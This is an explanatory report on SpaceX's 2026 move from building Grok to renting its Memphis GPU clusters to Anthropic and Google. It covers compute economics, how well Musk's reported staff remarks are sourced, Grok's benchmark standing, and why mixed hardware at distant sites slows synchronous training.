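# SpaceX's Turn in 2026 from Building Grok to Renting Computing Power to AI Rivals

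## How did a rocket company come to own AI data centres?

SpaceX is an American aerospace company that Elon Musk founded in 2002. It launches satellites and astronauts on its Falcon rockets and sells internet access through Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites in low orbit. Since February 2026 it has also owned xAI, the company Musk set up to build Grok, a family of AI models that competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Owning xAI gave SpaceX two very large data centre complexes in and around Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX began renting part of that computing power to Anthropic in May 2026 and soon took on Google as a customer. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that Musk had told staff the company was falling behind in AI and that renting out chips paid better than using them for its own products.

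### Chips, training and inference

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images for video games, which requires many simple multiplications at the same time. Running an AI model requires mostly the same kind of arithmetic. Nearly all the GPUs discussed in this report come from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

A modern language model is a long list of numbers called parameters. SpaceX (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that the model underlying Grok 4.5, released that July, has 1.5 trillion parameters. No single chip can hold that many, so developers connect thousands of GPUs with fast networking and supply them with storage, power and cooling. This system is called a GPU cluster, and the computing power it provides is called compute.

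Clusters do two kinds of work. The first is training, which builds the model. A program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words, for weeks or months, and developers then train the model further by scoring its attempts at tasks. All the GPUs in a training run are adjusting the same model, so they have to exchange corrections constantly and stay synchronised. A single slow chip or bad cable can therefore delay thousands of GPUs.

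Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the model answers a user's question in small pieces of text called tokens. A modest group of chips can hold one copy of the model, and a developer can run as many copies as it has customers for, even in different buildings. Inference can therefore run on a mix of hardware that would slow a large training run.

A frontier developer, a company whose general-purpose models are the best available or close to it, spends heavily on training before it has anything to sell. It then sells mostly inference. Consumers pay a monthly subscription, while businesses pay for staff accounts or pay by the token to connect their own software to the model. The glossary in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for its share sale, lists the usual range for Grok: three tiers of consumer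 subscription, versions for small teams, large organisations and governments, and an interface for programmers.

Renting out computing power is a different business from building AI models, because the owner of the chips doesn't need a good model of its own to earn the fee. It supplies working GPUs, and the customer brings its own model. SpaceX calls these contracts cloud services agreements. Under the ones it signed with Anthropic, Anthropic keeps all rights in its models and data.

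### One chip in the accounts

Whether renting out computing power pays better than building Grok depends a lot on the measure of profit. Suppose a company buys a chip for $100, expects it to last four years and rents it out for $60 a year. Electricity, repairs and staff cost another $10 a year.

The $60 is revenue, the money customers pay. The $100 is capital expenditure, money spent on a lasting asset. The company pays the full $100 at the start, but its accountants spread the cost over the chip's life, charging $25 a year against profit. This yearly charge is depreciation. Operating income is revenue minus running costs and depreciation, before interest and tax. Here it is $60 less $10 less $25, or $25.

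EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (amortisation is depreciation for things you can't touch, such as patents). It leaves out the $25 yearly charge, so EBITDA for the same chip in the same year is $50. Companies often "adjust" the figure by leaving out more costs. SpaceX's version also excludes the cost of paying employees in shares, restructuring charges and write-downs.

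After the first year, the owner has $50 less in the bank than before the purchase. The payback period, the time it takes to get the $100 back, is two years. If better chips make this one worthless after two years instead of four, depreciation doubles to $50 a year and operating income falls to zero, but EBITDA is still $50. EBITDA leaves out how quickly equipment loses its value, which is what is most likely to go wrong for a business whose main cost is equipment that ages fast.

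For the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX reported adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion for its AI division but an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Depreciation and amortisation of $1.89 billion made up most of the difference. The division's capital expenditure that quarter was $15.8 billion, more than eight times the depreciation and amortisation charge, so most of that spending had not yet reduced any profit figure.

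### From Grok to the Memphis data centres

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company released its first Grok model that November, a year after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. xAI tried to make up for its late start with hardware, taking over the shell of an existing building in Memphis and filling it with GPUs. According to the May 2026 version of SpaceX's prospectus, the first cluster at this site, Colossus, came online in 122 days. A larger project, Colossus II, followed, with data centres in Memphis and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

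SpaceX described itself in the prospectus as the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". "Coherent" means that the machines can work together on one job, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. But SpaceX also gave the combined capacity of Colossus and Colossus II as about 1.0 gigawatt, so Colossus II alone was smaller than that.

The theory behind the building was simple. SpaceX argued that for hard reasoning tasks compute is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence", and that a developer owning its data centres can train models more cheaply and more often than one that waits for somebody else's capacity. It pointed to Grok's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, where by its account Grok had reached the frontier within two years of its first release and faster than other developers reported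 doing. On this view the data centres existed for Grok's sake. (Grok's later standing against its rivals is a less flattering story.)

SpaceX acquired the data centres through two mergers among Musk's companies. On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk had acquired in 2022. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, and X with it. Because Musk controlled the companies on both sides, SpaceX restated its past accounts as if they had been one business all along. The AI revenue and losses that SpaceX reports for 2024 and 2025 therefore come from companies it did not yet own, and the revenue includes X's advertising income.

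SpaceX told investors that it made the purchase because it expects to put AI computers on satellites, where sunlight is plentiful, and already has the rockets and satellite factories to do so. The June prospectus gave 2028 as the earliest start, but Musk said on the August earnings call that launches would begin in 2027, according to the transcript published by SpaceX (2026). Both dates are well after the purchase, and the plan for orbit doesn't explain why SpaceX needed buildings in Tennessee.

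A plainer reason may be that the AI business needed someone else's cash. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz's breakdown of the 2025 figures, AI brought in $3.2 billion of revenue, 17% of the total, and took $12.7 billion of capital expenditure, about three-fifths of the total. According to the prospectus, it also lost $6.4 billion from operations, more than the $4.4 billion that the division containing Starlink earned. SpaceX had Starlink's profits to offer and a stock market listing on the way.

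### From builder to landlord

The first outside company to get computing power from SpaceX in 2026 was one that SpaceX meant to buy. In April it signed an agreement with Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the AI coding tool Cursor. SpaceX would supply GPUs, the two companies would work on models together, and SpaceX gained the right to acquire Anysphere at a value of $60 billion. If SpaceX had decided not to buy, it would have owed $10 billion in fees. SpaceX expected Cursor's step-by-step records of how programmers work with AI to be good training material for Grok. Cursor also offered a way to put Grok in front of paying professionals.

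SpaceX first rented computing power to a direct competitor in May, when Anthropic agreed to take capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II for a fixed $1.25 billion a month once all of it was running. SpaceX described the deal to investors as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity" while it trained its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, and said it could later take the capacity back for its own use. On its 4 August earnings call, SpaceX said it was adding capacity to meet the needs of companies including Anthropic and Google.

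SpaceX's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June. The share sale raised about $85.7 billion after costs, and two weeks later the company borrowed another $25 billion by selling bonds. A lack of money no longer kept it from building more data centres. Musk was expected to hold about 82% of the votes, according to the June prospectus, so it was still essentially his decision how to divide computing power between Grok and the customers renting it.

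On 4 August Musk said that the Cursor purchase should close "quite soon", and it closed in time to add to revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, an independent financial newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), noted that SpaceX paid in its own shares.

SpaceX published its results for that quarter on 20 October, with its AI division renamed Super Intelligence. The division's revenue was $7.56 billion, up from $2.56 billion three months earlier. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) compares this with $5.25 billion for the division containing Starlink. The revenue from compute rentals can't be determined from the Super Intelligence total, which also includes Grok subscriptions, Cursor and advertising on X. SpaceX reports a separate figure only for the advertising, which came to $538 million according to *SpaceX Reports 1.7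 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Installed capacity

SpaceX measures its GPU fleet in nameplate gigawatts. Cape Fear Advisors, drawing on the company's second-quarter filing, explain that this figure is the number of GPUs installed at the end of the period multiplied by the power each one draws with its supporting electronics. It excludes cooling and wiring losses, so a site draws more power from the grid than its nameplate figure. It also includes installed chips that nobody is using. Cape Fear Advisors assume that current hardware draws 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts per chip, which makes one gigawatt equivalent to about 500,000 to 700,000 GPUs.

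| Date | Nameplate gigawatts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 0.3 | SpaceX |
| June 2025 | 0.4 | SpaceX |
| September 2025 | 0.6 | Cape Fear Advisors |
| End of 2025 | 0.8 | SpaceX |
| March 2026 | 1.0 | SpaceX |
| June 2026 | 1.4 | SpaceX |
| September 2026 | 1.7 | EconoTimes |

In August SpaceX expected to end 2026 with more than 2 gigawatts of computing capacity. By the October call its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, had raised that forecast to between 2.5 and 3. To meet it, SpaceX would have to add 0.8 to 1.3 gigawatts between October and December, after adding 0.3 between July and September. Johnsen also gave a figure for the end of October, which would have helped show whether SpaceX was on track, but published transcripts disagree on whether he said nearly 2 gigawatts or 2.2. Musk said on the same call that he would be surprised by anything under 13 gigawatts at the end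 of 2027, more than seven times the capacity in September.

Even the lower forecasts imply far more compute than xAI had when it was building only for Grok. xAI's total capacity was 0.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025, the last reporting date before the merger, and SpaceX has since added more than that amount.

### Timeline

- 2023: Musk founds xAI, which releases the first Grok model in November.
- 2024: The first Colossus cluster starts work in Memphis.
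- 28 March 2025: xAI buys X.
- 2 February 2026: SpaceX buys xAI.
- April 2026: SpaceX agrees to supply Cursor with compute and gains the right to buy it for $60 billion.
- May 2026: Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus and Colossus II.
- 12 June 2026: SpaceX shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange.
- July 2026: SpaceX releases Grok 4.5.
- 4 August 2026: SpaceX names Google, beside Anthropic, as a company it is adding compute for.
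- August to September 2026: SpaceX completes the purchase of Cursor.
- 20 October 2026: SpaceX reports third-quarter results, with its AI division renamed Super Intelligence.
- November 2026: The New York Times reports Musk's remarks to staff about Grok and the rental business.

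## What did Musk reportedly tell SpaceX staff, and how firm is the evidence?

On 23 November 2026, the New York Times reported that Musk had recently told employees that SpaceX was behind Anthropic, OpenAI and other rivals in developing AI. He reportedly added that the company would earn more by renting computing power to competitors than by keeping all of it for its own products. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 retold the Times report in detail in *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026). *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes more of Musk's words and notes that SpaceX did not comment.

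Most other coverage repeats the Times, so many articles about the same remark still count as one piece of evidence. The Times also had better evidence for some of what it reported than for the rest. The table lists the main items with the dates and sourcing that IT之家 and Ehsan give.

| What the Times reported | Date | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX is behind in AI, and renting out chips pays better than keeping them for its own products | Shortly before 23 November | Paraphrase of remarks to staff |
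| "Revenue per GPU" matters and benchmarks don't | No date given | Direct quotation |
| Musk renames the engineers' group chat | August | Internal messages that the Times saw |
| Musk warns that wasting GPUs can cost people their jobs | No date given | Paraphrase, told alongside the chat messages |
| Engineers explain their GPU use every week | Since the June share listing | People familiar with the matter |
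| SpaceX closes its AI companions project | September | No source given |
| SpaceX moves Tesla engineers off the Digital Optimus project | Autumn | No source given |
| SpaceX disbands the Grok Imagine team | November | Internal memo |
| The head of the AI unit tells staff that SpaceX trails Anthropic | November | Remarks at a staff meeting, no source given |

The first item made the headlines, but its sourcing is some of the thinnest. IT之家 and Ehsan both paraphrase it without quoting Musk comparing the two businesses. The Times cited three people familiar with the matter. According to Faisal (2026), in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, they described what Musk told staff, but according to IT之家, they described the rental business and the billions of dollars it brings in each month. If IT之家 is right, the three may know what the contracts pay without having heard Musk talk about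 them.

Nicolas Owens, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, said that SpaceX takes in far more from renting out computing power than from Grok. He thought renting might also bring a better short-term return than running SpaceX's own AI products on the same servers, because Grok is not a leading model. His opinion makes the claim plausible, but he is an outsider, so it is not evidence of what Musk said.

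### "Revenue per GPU, not benchmarks"

The longest direct quotation from Musk is about how the engineers who build Grok should measure success. "At the end of the day," he told staff in Ehsan's version, what matters for competitiveness is "revenue per GPU, not benchmarks", which are standard tests for comparing models. SpaceX had previously used one of these tests, GPQA Diamond, to show investors how quickly Grok had caught up.

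Revenue per GPU is a company's income over some period divided by the number of chips it used. Suppose a company owns 100 chips. It rents out 60 of them for $60 a year each and uses the other 40 for its own chatbot, which brings in $800 a year in subscriptions. Its total revenue is $4,400, or $44 per GPU. It can raise that figure by selling more subscriptions, or it can decide that the chatbot team needs only 30 chips and rent out the other ten, which adds $600 and brings the figure to $50.

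The second method is quicker, but it sacrifices future sales if those ten chips were training next year's model. A chip used for training earns nothing until the model is finished, so renting it out immediately raises revenue per GPU. The lost subscriptions to the better model don't show up until later. A research team that took revenue per GPU literally as its measure would always have a reason to give up its training chips.

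Musk seems to have tried to improve both parts of the ratio. IT之家, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that after SpaceX's listing he began making engineers explain their GPU use at weekly meetings and paid more attention to how SpaceX charges Grok users.

The rest of the quotation doesn't fit well with the idea that Musk now prefers renting. He said a company that can't pay for its GPUs will "either go bankrupt or you become a computer rental company", which makes renting one of two bad outcomes for an AI developer. He finished by telling staff to "move the needle on revenue". Musk was demanding that Grok earn enough to pay for its chips. Ehsan concludes that by Musk's own measure renting wins until Grok closes the gap with its rivals. The arithmetic supports that conclusion, but it is Ehsan's, not Musk's.

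Ehsan doesn't say when Musk made the statement or whether he made it in writing or aloud. The wording is exact enough to suggest that the Times had it in writing.

### The group chat

The best-documented item is the name of a group chat for several hundred engineers from the AI unit. Musk had posted figures there showing that SpaceX was behind its competitors. He also told some of the engineers to report there every week and justify their use of expensive GPUs. According to IT之家, internal messages seen by the Times show that in August Musk briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, also says the change was brief.

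Reporters saw the messages, so this item doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a meeting. But it is only six words long, and the retellings omit what prompted Musk to change the name and how the engineers responded. Without that context, it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

Musk also warned staff that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind could be fired, and called such waste a betrayal of the team. IT之家 reports this straight after the renaming, so it may come from the same messages, but gives no separate date. The warning changed somewhat as other outlets repeated it. The headline of *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) explains that wasting GPUs is a firing offence "because Anthropic and Google are paying billions to rent that exact capacity". That reason makes economic sense, since SpaceX loses potential rent when a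 chip sits idle, but in IT之家's account Musk's reason was that SpaceX was losing to its competitors.

In 2025, by the same account, xAI was using less than half of the computing power at Colossus. Several executives suggested renting out the idle part to recover some of the cost, but Musk refused. He changed his mind only in April 2026, when Anthropic asked to rent capacity. This agrees with what SpaceX told investors about the Anthropic deal, that the rentals began with chips Grok wasn't using. SpaceX faced the harder choice later, when a customer and the Grok team wanted the same chips.

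### The team cuts

The Times also reported changes to three AI projects between September and November. The first came in September, when SpaceX closed its companions project, which Musk himself had promoted. The project offered animated characters that talked with users in real time, including one called Ani that would undress on request.

In the autumn SpaceX moved resources away from Digital Optimus, a joint project with Tesla, which Musk also runs. The project was meant to train Grok to do office work, and early on the team had Grok play the video games Diablo and League of Legends by itself. According to IT之家, the team fell short of Musk's expectations, and the Tesla engineers moved to working on Grok's core model and its coding ability.

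The largest reported cut came in November, when Mike Nicolls, who runs the AI unit, announced that he was disbanding the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, SpaceX's image and video generator. He wrote in an internal memo that the change would better align the unit's structure and resources with its key business priorities. At a staff meeting that month, he said several times that SpaceX was behind Anthropic in AI.

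The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* provides separate evidence for the Grok Imagine cut. It was online by 13 November, ten days before the Times report, and cites people familiar with the situation. Both reports say the cut affected about 60 people, but The Information's differs in saying that those SpaceX laid off made up "most of the team". If so, the whole team must have been larger than 60, and some of its members may have stayed.

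Less careful retellings misreported the cuts. Kitson calls the companions an "AI tutoring programme" and dates the end of the Grok Imagine team to September.

The cuts seem meant to narrow SpaceX's AI work to the parts it thinks can make money, chiefly the main model and coding, rather than to make room for tenants. The reported reasons don't mention tenants. Nicolls wrote about business priorities, and the Digital Optimus team had disappointed Musk. SpaceX also moved the Tesla engineers to the central Grok model, which would be an unlikely move if it were giving up on building one.

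A public announcement Musk made a month earlier, in October, may help to explain the Grok Imagine decision. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that Grok Bot, another of SpaceX's AI products, would use other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and the image generator Midjourney. His test was "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome". If SpaceX is willing to offer its customers another company's image generator, it has less need for a large team building its own.

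### What Musk says in public

Musk had been saying publicly for months that his AI company was behind. In March he wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was starting again from scratch, as Pearl (2026) recounts in *Not 'Used to Losing'*.

Musk went further in July, when an X user suggested that he could cripple Anthropic because it depended on SpaceX's computing power. He replied that this was "not my style" and that he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic", which was "obviously currently the leader in AI". eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* contrasts this with his earlier view that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". On 9 July, Zimmermann (2026) also reported the post in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. So Musk's view that a competitor and customer had the best models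 was public four months before the Times report.

He told the staff of Cursor much the same in August. He joined a video meeting with them around the 15th, the day SpaceX completed its purchase of the coding company. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that he told them SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing. According to Pearl, the account comes from five anonymous insiders. Musk reportedly praised Anthropic and said that Grok badly needed to catch up. He also reportedly said that he expected AI to become too advanced for people to control, and gave this as a reason for SpaceX to build it before other companies did.

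On 18 November, five days before the Times published its report, Musk spoke by video link at the newspaper's DealBook conference. AFP's *Musk says he feels 'pretty foolish' for failed US election spending* (2026) led with his regrets about political donations.

The claim that Musk thinks SpaceX is behind is therefore very well supported. He said it in public, insiders told a second news organisation that he had said it to Cursor's staff, and Nicolls reportedly repeated it in November. The Times is the only source for the claim that Musk thinks renting pays better than Grok. His posts from March and July don't compare the two businesses, and neither does his reported address to Cursor's staff.

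### Defeat or taunt?

Many headlines presented the group chat's name as an admission. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026), for example, states in its summary that Musk "reportedly admitted SpaceX cannot compete with AI rivals". There are reasons to take the name literally. Musk had already publicly called Anthropic the leader, and Anthropic was already paying SpaceX rent. According to IT之家, the two companies kept signing and amending rental agreements until October. By November the AI unit, including its rental income, was bringing in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

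The name could also have been a taunt, meant to embarrass the engineers into working harder. It was up only briefly, and the people who saw it were responsible for making it untrue. In the same chat, Musk was posting figures that showed them losing and demanding weekly accounts of their GPUs. His remark about becoming a "computer rental company" also works as a threat. In August, SpaceX also completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which Musk presented to Cursor's staff as his way of catching up. If he had accepted defeat, he would have had little reason to buy the company or tell its employees that he wasn't used to losing.

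The chat name was more likely a taunt, though it works as one only because the engineers knew SpaceX was behind. The messages show that Musk was unhappy about this and wanted Grok to start earning enough to cover the cost of its chips, but not that he had decided to stop competing. The chat name also doesn't establish whether renting is the better business, which depends on what the customers pay and what the data centres cost.

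## Why has so much computing power not made Grok a leading model?

Between June 2025 and September 2026, Musk's AI hardware roughly quadrupled. Grok improved a great deal, but its competitors improved more. In the summer of 2025 Grok briefly ranked first on a widely used index, but by the autumn of 2026 it ranked below the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Grok's test scores

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Scientific American reported that it ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high. The company behind the index tests AI models on exams and practical tasks and combines the results into one score. xAI was only two years old, so its theory that hardware could make up for a late start looked sound.

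The lead didn't last, and a year later Grok was catching up again. On 8 July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the new Grok 4.5 a score of 54, up from 38 for Grok 4.3. It ranked fourth, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. By 16 July three newer models had passed it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026): OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and GPT-5.6 Terra (55), and Kimi K3 (57) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

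On 12 August SpaceXAI, as SpaceX now calls its AI unit, released Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gives it a score of 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62). It also cost less than Opus 5, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25.

Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, published that week, argued that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had "muscled their way back into AI's elite ranks". This was a reasonable view, since Grok was two points behind the leader at less than half the price. But John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios that he wouldn't say the two companies had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and Axios added that the leading labs had stronger unreleased models.

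Musk predicted that the next version, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models". IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that a month later, on 14 September, he lowered his forecast, rating Grok 4.7 about equal to Claude Opus 5.0 but not to Opus 5.1. He thought that Grok 4.9, two versions later, might match OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on seven tests, but leaves out GPT-6 Astra. Grok scored higher on three, including electrical engineering (64.0% to 56.4%) and legal work (19.6% to 6.7%). It scored lower on the other four, by the widest margin on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long tasks that the model does by typing commands into a computer (38.0% to 57.9%).

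On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index. Tests with private questions or hidden answers now make up 60% of the score, so developers can less easily train their models on the test material.

| Model | Developer | Score on the new index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
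| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceX | 31 |

The Grok score is for the older model and comes from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, a page that the company keeps updating. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Gemini 4 Argon came sixth, so Grok 4.7 scored at most 50 if Artificial Analysis had tested it by then. Grok 4.7 probably scores well above 31, because SpaceXAI built it on a larger base model and reported almost twice Grok 4.6's result on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

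Grok 4.6 was two points behind the leader in August and is 27 points behind on the new index. The gap grew partly because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released better models, and partly because some of the old tests had become too easy to separate the top models. Grok 4.6 scored 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in line with the leaders, but only 17% on version 4.0, where Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 67%. It scored 3% on a new test of scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis also dropped a test of office work on which Grok 4.6 had come second.

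The leaders are the same on a second index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On 23 October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in joint first place, with Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. On 11 November Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which Grok 4.6 had matched in August, is a rough guide to Grok's position. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Sol at 162.

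Grok's popularity is harder to measure. SpaceX said in August that token consumption tripled after it released Grok 4.5, but did not give the earlier figure. *Grok 4.7 Handled 20% of Cyber Week AI Orders* (Voss, 2026) cites data from Forter, a company that screens online purchases for fraud, on orders that AI agents placed during the late-November sales. A 20% share is a good result for Grok, but shopping by AI agents is a narrow market, and the figure is weak evidence of how many people use Grok for coding or office work.

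### Grok 5 is late

Musk has been promising a much larger model, Grok 5, for over a year. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) traces the delays. In November 2025 Musk told an investment conference it would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. xAI then planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. On 8 April Musk said Colossus II was training seven models at the same time, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which of them would become Grok 5.

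On the August earnings call he said that Grok 5 "should be out before the end of this year". On 10 November an X user asked him whether Grok 4.8 would beat Claude Opus 5.5. He said no, called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, and said Grok 5 should be able to beat it, perhaps in another two or three months, which would be January or February 2027. As of 7 December 2026, SpaceX hadn't released Grok 5 and several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing, according to 新智元.

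Each delay also means Grok 5 has to compete with stronger rivals. Anthropic's best Opus model was Opus 5 in August and Opus 5.5 by October. 新智元 reports that possible test output from an Opus 5.6 was already circulating online in early December.

### Trouble at Colossus 1

One explanation for Grok's slow progress is that SpaceX's chips didn't work well together. In June, Ludlow (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* that SpaceX had meant to train its most advanced models on three data centre campuses linked into one cluster. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told him of three problems with including Colossus 1, the original Memphis site.

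Colossus 1 had three problems. The first was latency, the delay before data sent from one machine reaches another, because the other two campuses are more than ten miles away. The second was ageing network equipment, which made the delays worse. The third was its mixture of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the newer Blackwell generation and some older processors, while SpaceX built the other campuses more uniformly around Blackwell. SpaceX decided that the site was worth more to other companies than to its own engineers, and rented all of it to Anthropic.

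SpaceX didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. It has said that it was renting out unused capacity, which is compatible with Ludlow's account, because chips that don't fit into the main training run are likely to stand idle. Ludlow's report is harder to reconcile with SpaceX's claim to a "coherent" gigawatt-scale cluster, because the company's sites reached a gigawatt only when counted together.

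### Why the slowest machine sets the pace

A large training run divides its work among many workers. A worker here means a chip, or a group of chips, that holds one copy of the model. In synchronous training, the usual method, they repeat the same cycle many thousands of times:

1. Every worker starts with identical parameters and receives a different portion of the training text.
2. Each worker predicts the text, measures its errors, and calculates how to adjust every parameter to make those errors smaller.
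3. The workers exchange these corrections and average them.
4. Every worker applies the average, so that all the copies are identical again, and the next cycle begins.

The delay comes at the third stage. No worker can start the next cycle until the average is complete, and that requires corrections from every worker. Each cycle therefore takes as long as the slowest worker needs, plus the time for the exchange.

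Suppose 1,000 machines are training a model, and each processes one unit of text per cycle. The 900 with new chips take 1.0 second, and the 100 with old chips take 1.6 seconds. The new machines have to wait 0.6 seconds each cycle for the old ones, so the whole group finishes 1,000 units every 1.6 seconds, or 625 units a second. The 900 new machines alone would finish 900 units a second, so adding the 100 old ones makes training about 30% slower.

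Engineers can reduce the waste by giving the old chips less to do. If each slow worker receives 0.625 of a unit, it also finishes in 1.0 second, and the whole cluster processes 962.5 units a second. That is only 7% more than the fast workers process alone, and the gain disappears if connecting the old machines adds more than 0.07 seconds to each cycle.

Distance can use up that margin. Light takes about 0.08 milliseconds to travel ten miles through optical fibre, which is negligible for one message. But a thousand messages that must cross one after another add 0.08 seconds to each cycle.

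The capacity of the link matters too. A full set of corrections for the 1.5 trillion parameters of the model underlying Grok 4.5, at two bytes each, is 3 terabytes. A link that carries one terabit a second would take 24 seconds to send them, and a link a hundred times faster would take about a quarter of a second. Engineers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often, but then they have to make sure the model still learns just as well.

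SpaceX hasn't published its own figures, so these are illustrative. They show why a company might give up on connecting an older site to a newer one even when it is short of chips.

### Inference on the same machines

Inference avoids this problem because no copy of the finished model has to wait for another. In the example, the 900 fast workers would still finish 900 units a second and the 100 slow ones would add 62.5, for a total of 962.5 without any rebalancing.

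Users won't notice the delay from ten miles of fibre either. It adds a fraction of a millisecond, while Grok 4.6 takes about 25 seconds to begin its answer at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis.

Large models are harder to run on old chips. A Hopper H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 1.5 trillion parameters needs at least 19 of them, even at one byte per parameter, with good connections between them. Smaller models are easier to fit, and Musk said on the August call that they are improving so fast that even an H100 might one day run an AI comparable to a human engineer.

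The problems at Colossus 1 are therefore a good explanation for why SpaceX rented out that site, but they explain less about Grok. SpaceX kept capacity at the newer, more uniform campuses for its own models, and in April it could still train seven of them there at once. Losing Colossus 1 limited the size of the largest possible training run, but it doesn't explain why Grok 4.6 did so badly on the harder tests.

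### Did the tenants take Grok's chips?

SpaceX may also now be giving Grok too little of its compute. On the August call, an analyst asked how much capacity SpaceX would have to hold back from customers to train Grok. Musk said he expected that share to fall over time to "maybe 10%", with much more going to inference and rentals.

This was a loose forecast, so we can't use it to work out how much compute Grok gets today. Ten percent could also be a lot of computing power. If SpaceX reaches the 13 gigawatts that Musk forecast in October for the end of 2027, 10% would be 1.3 gigawatts, more than all the capacity xAI had at the end of 2025.

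The order of events is a bigger problem for this explanation. Two months before SpaceX rented anything to Anthropic, Musk was already saying publicly that xAI had to start again, and much of Colossus had reportedly stood idle in 2025. The rentals therefore don't explain why Grok fell behind, though they could still slow it down from now on, especially if Grok 5 needs more machines than Musk has set aside.

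### Departures

Musk reorganised xAI early in 2026. In April, The Information reported in *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI* that the reorganisation had caused mass departures. Losing experienced researchers can do lasting damage, because much of what they know about training large models isn't written down. Those who remain may have to repeat experiments that have already failed.

But Musk already thought the company was behind when he reorganised it, so the departures can't have caused it to fall behind in the first place. Grok's scores also rose after people left. Grok 4.5 came out in July and scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.6 gained another five points in just over a month. The departures may have slowed Grok's progress, but there is no good way to tell by how much.

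### Rebuilding the software

Musk has partly blamed software for the recent delays. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that xAI replaced two widely used programs, JAX and SGLang, with its own systems written in C and C++. JAX is a Google toolkit for the calculations involved in training, and SGLang runs finished models. C and C++ give programmers closer control of the hardware but require them to write and test far more code themselves.

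According to 新智元, the rewrite took six to eight months and covered training, reinforcement learning and inference. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which the model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. To help, SpaceX brought in engineers who had written software for Starlink and the Starship rocket.

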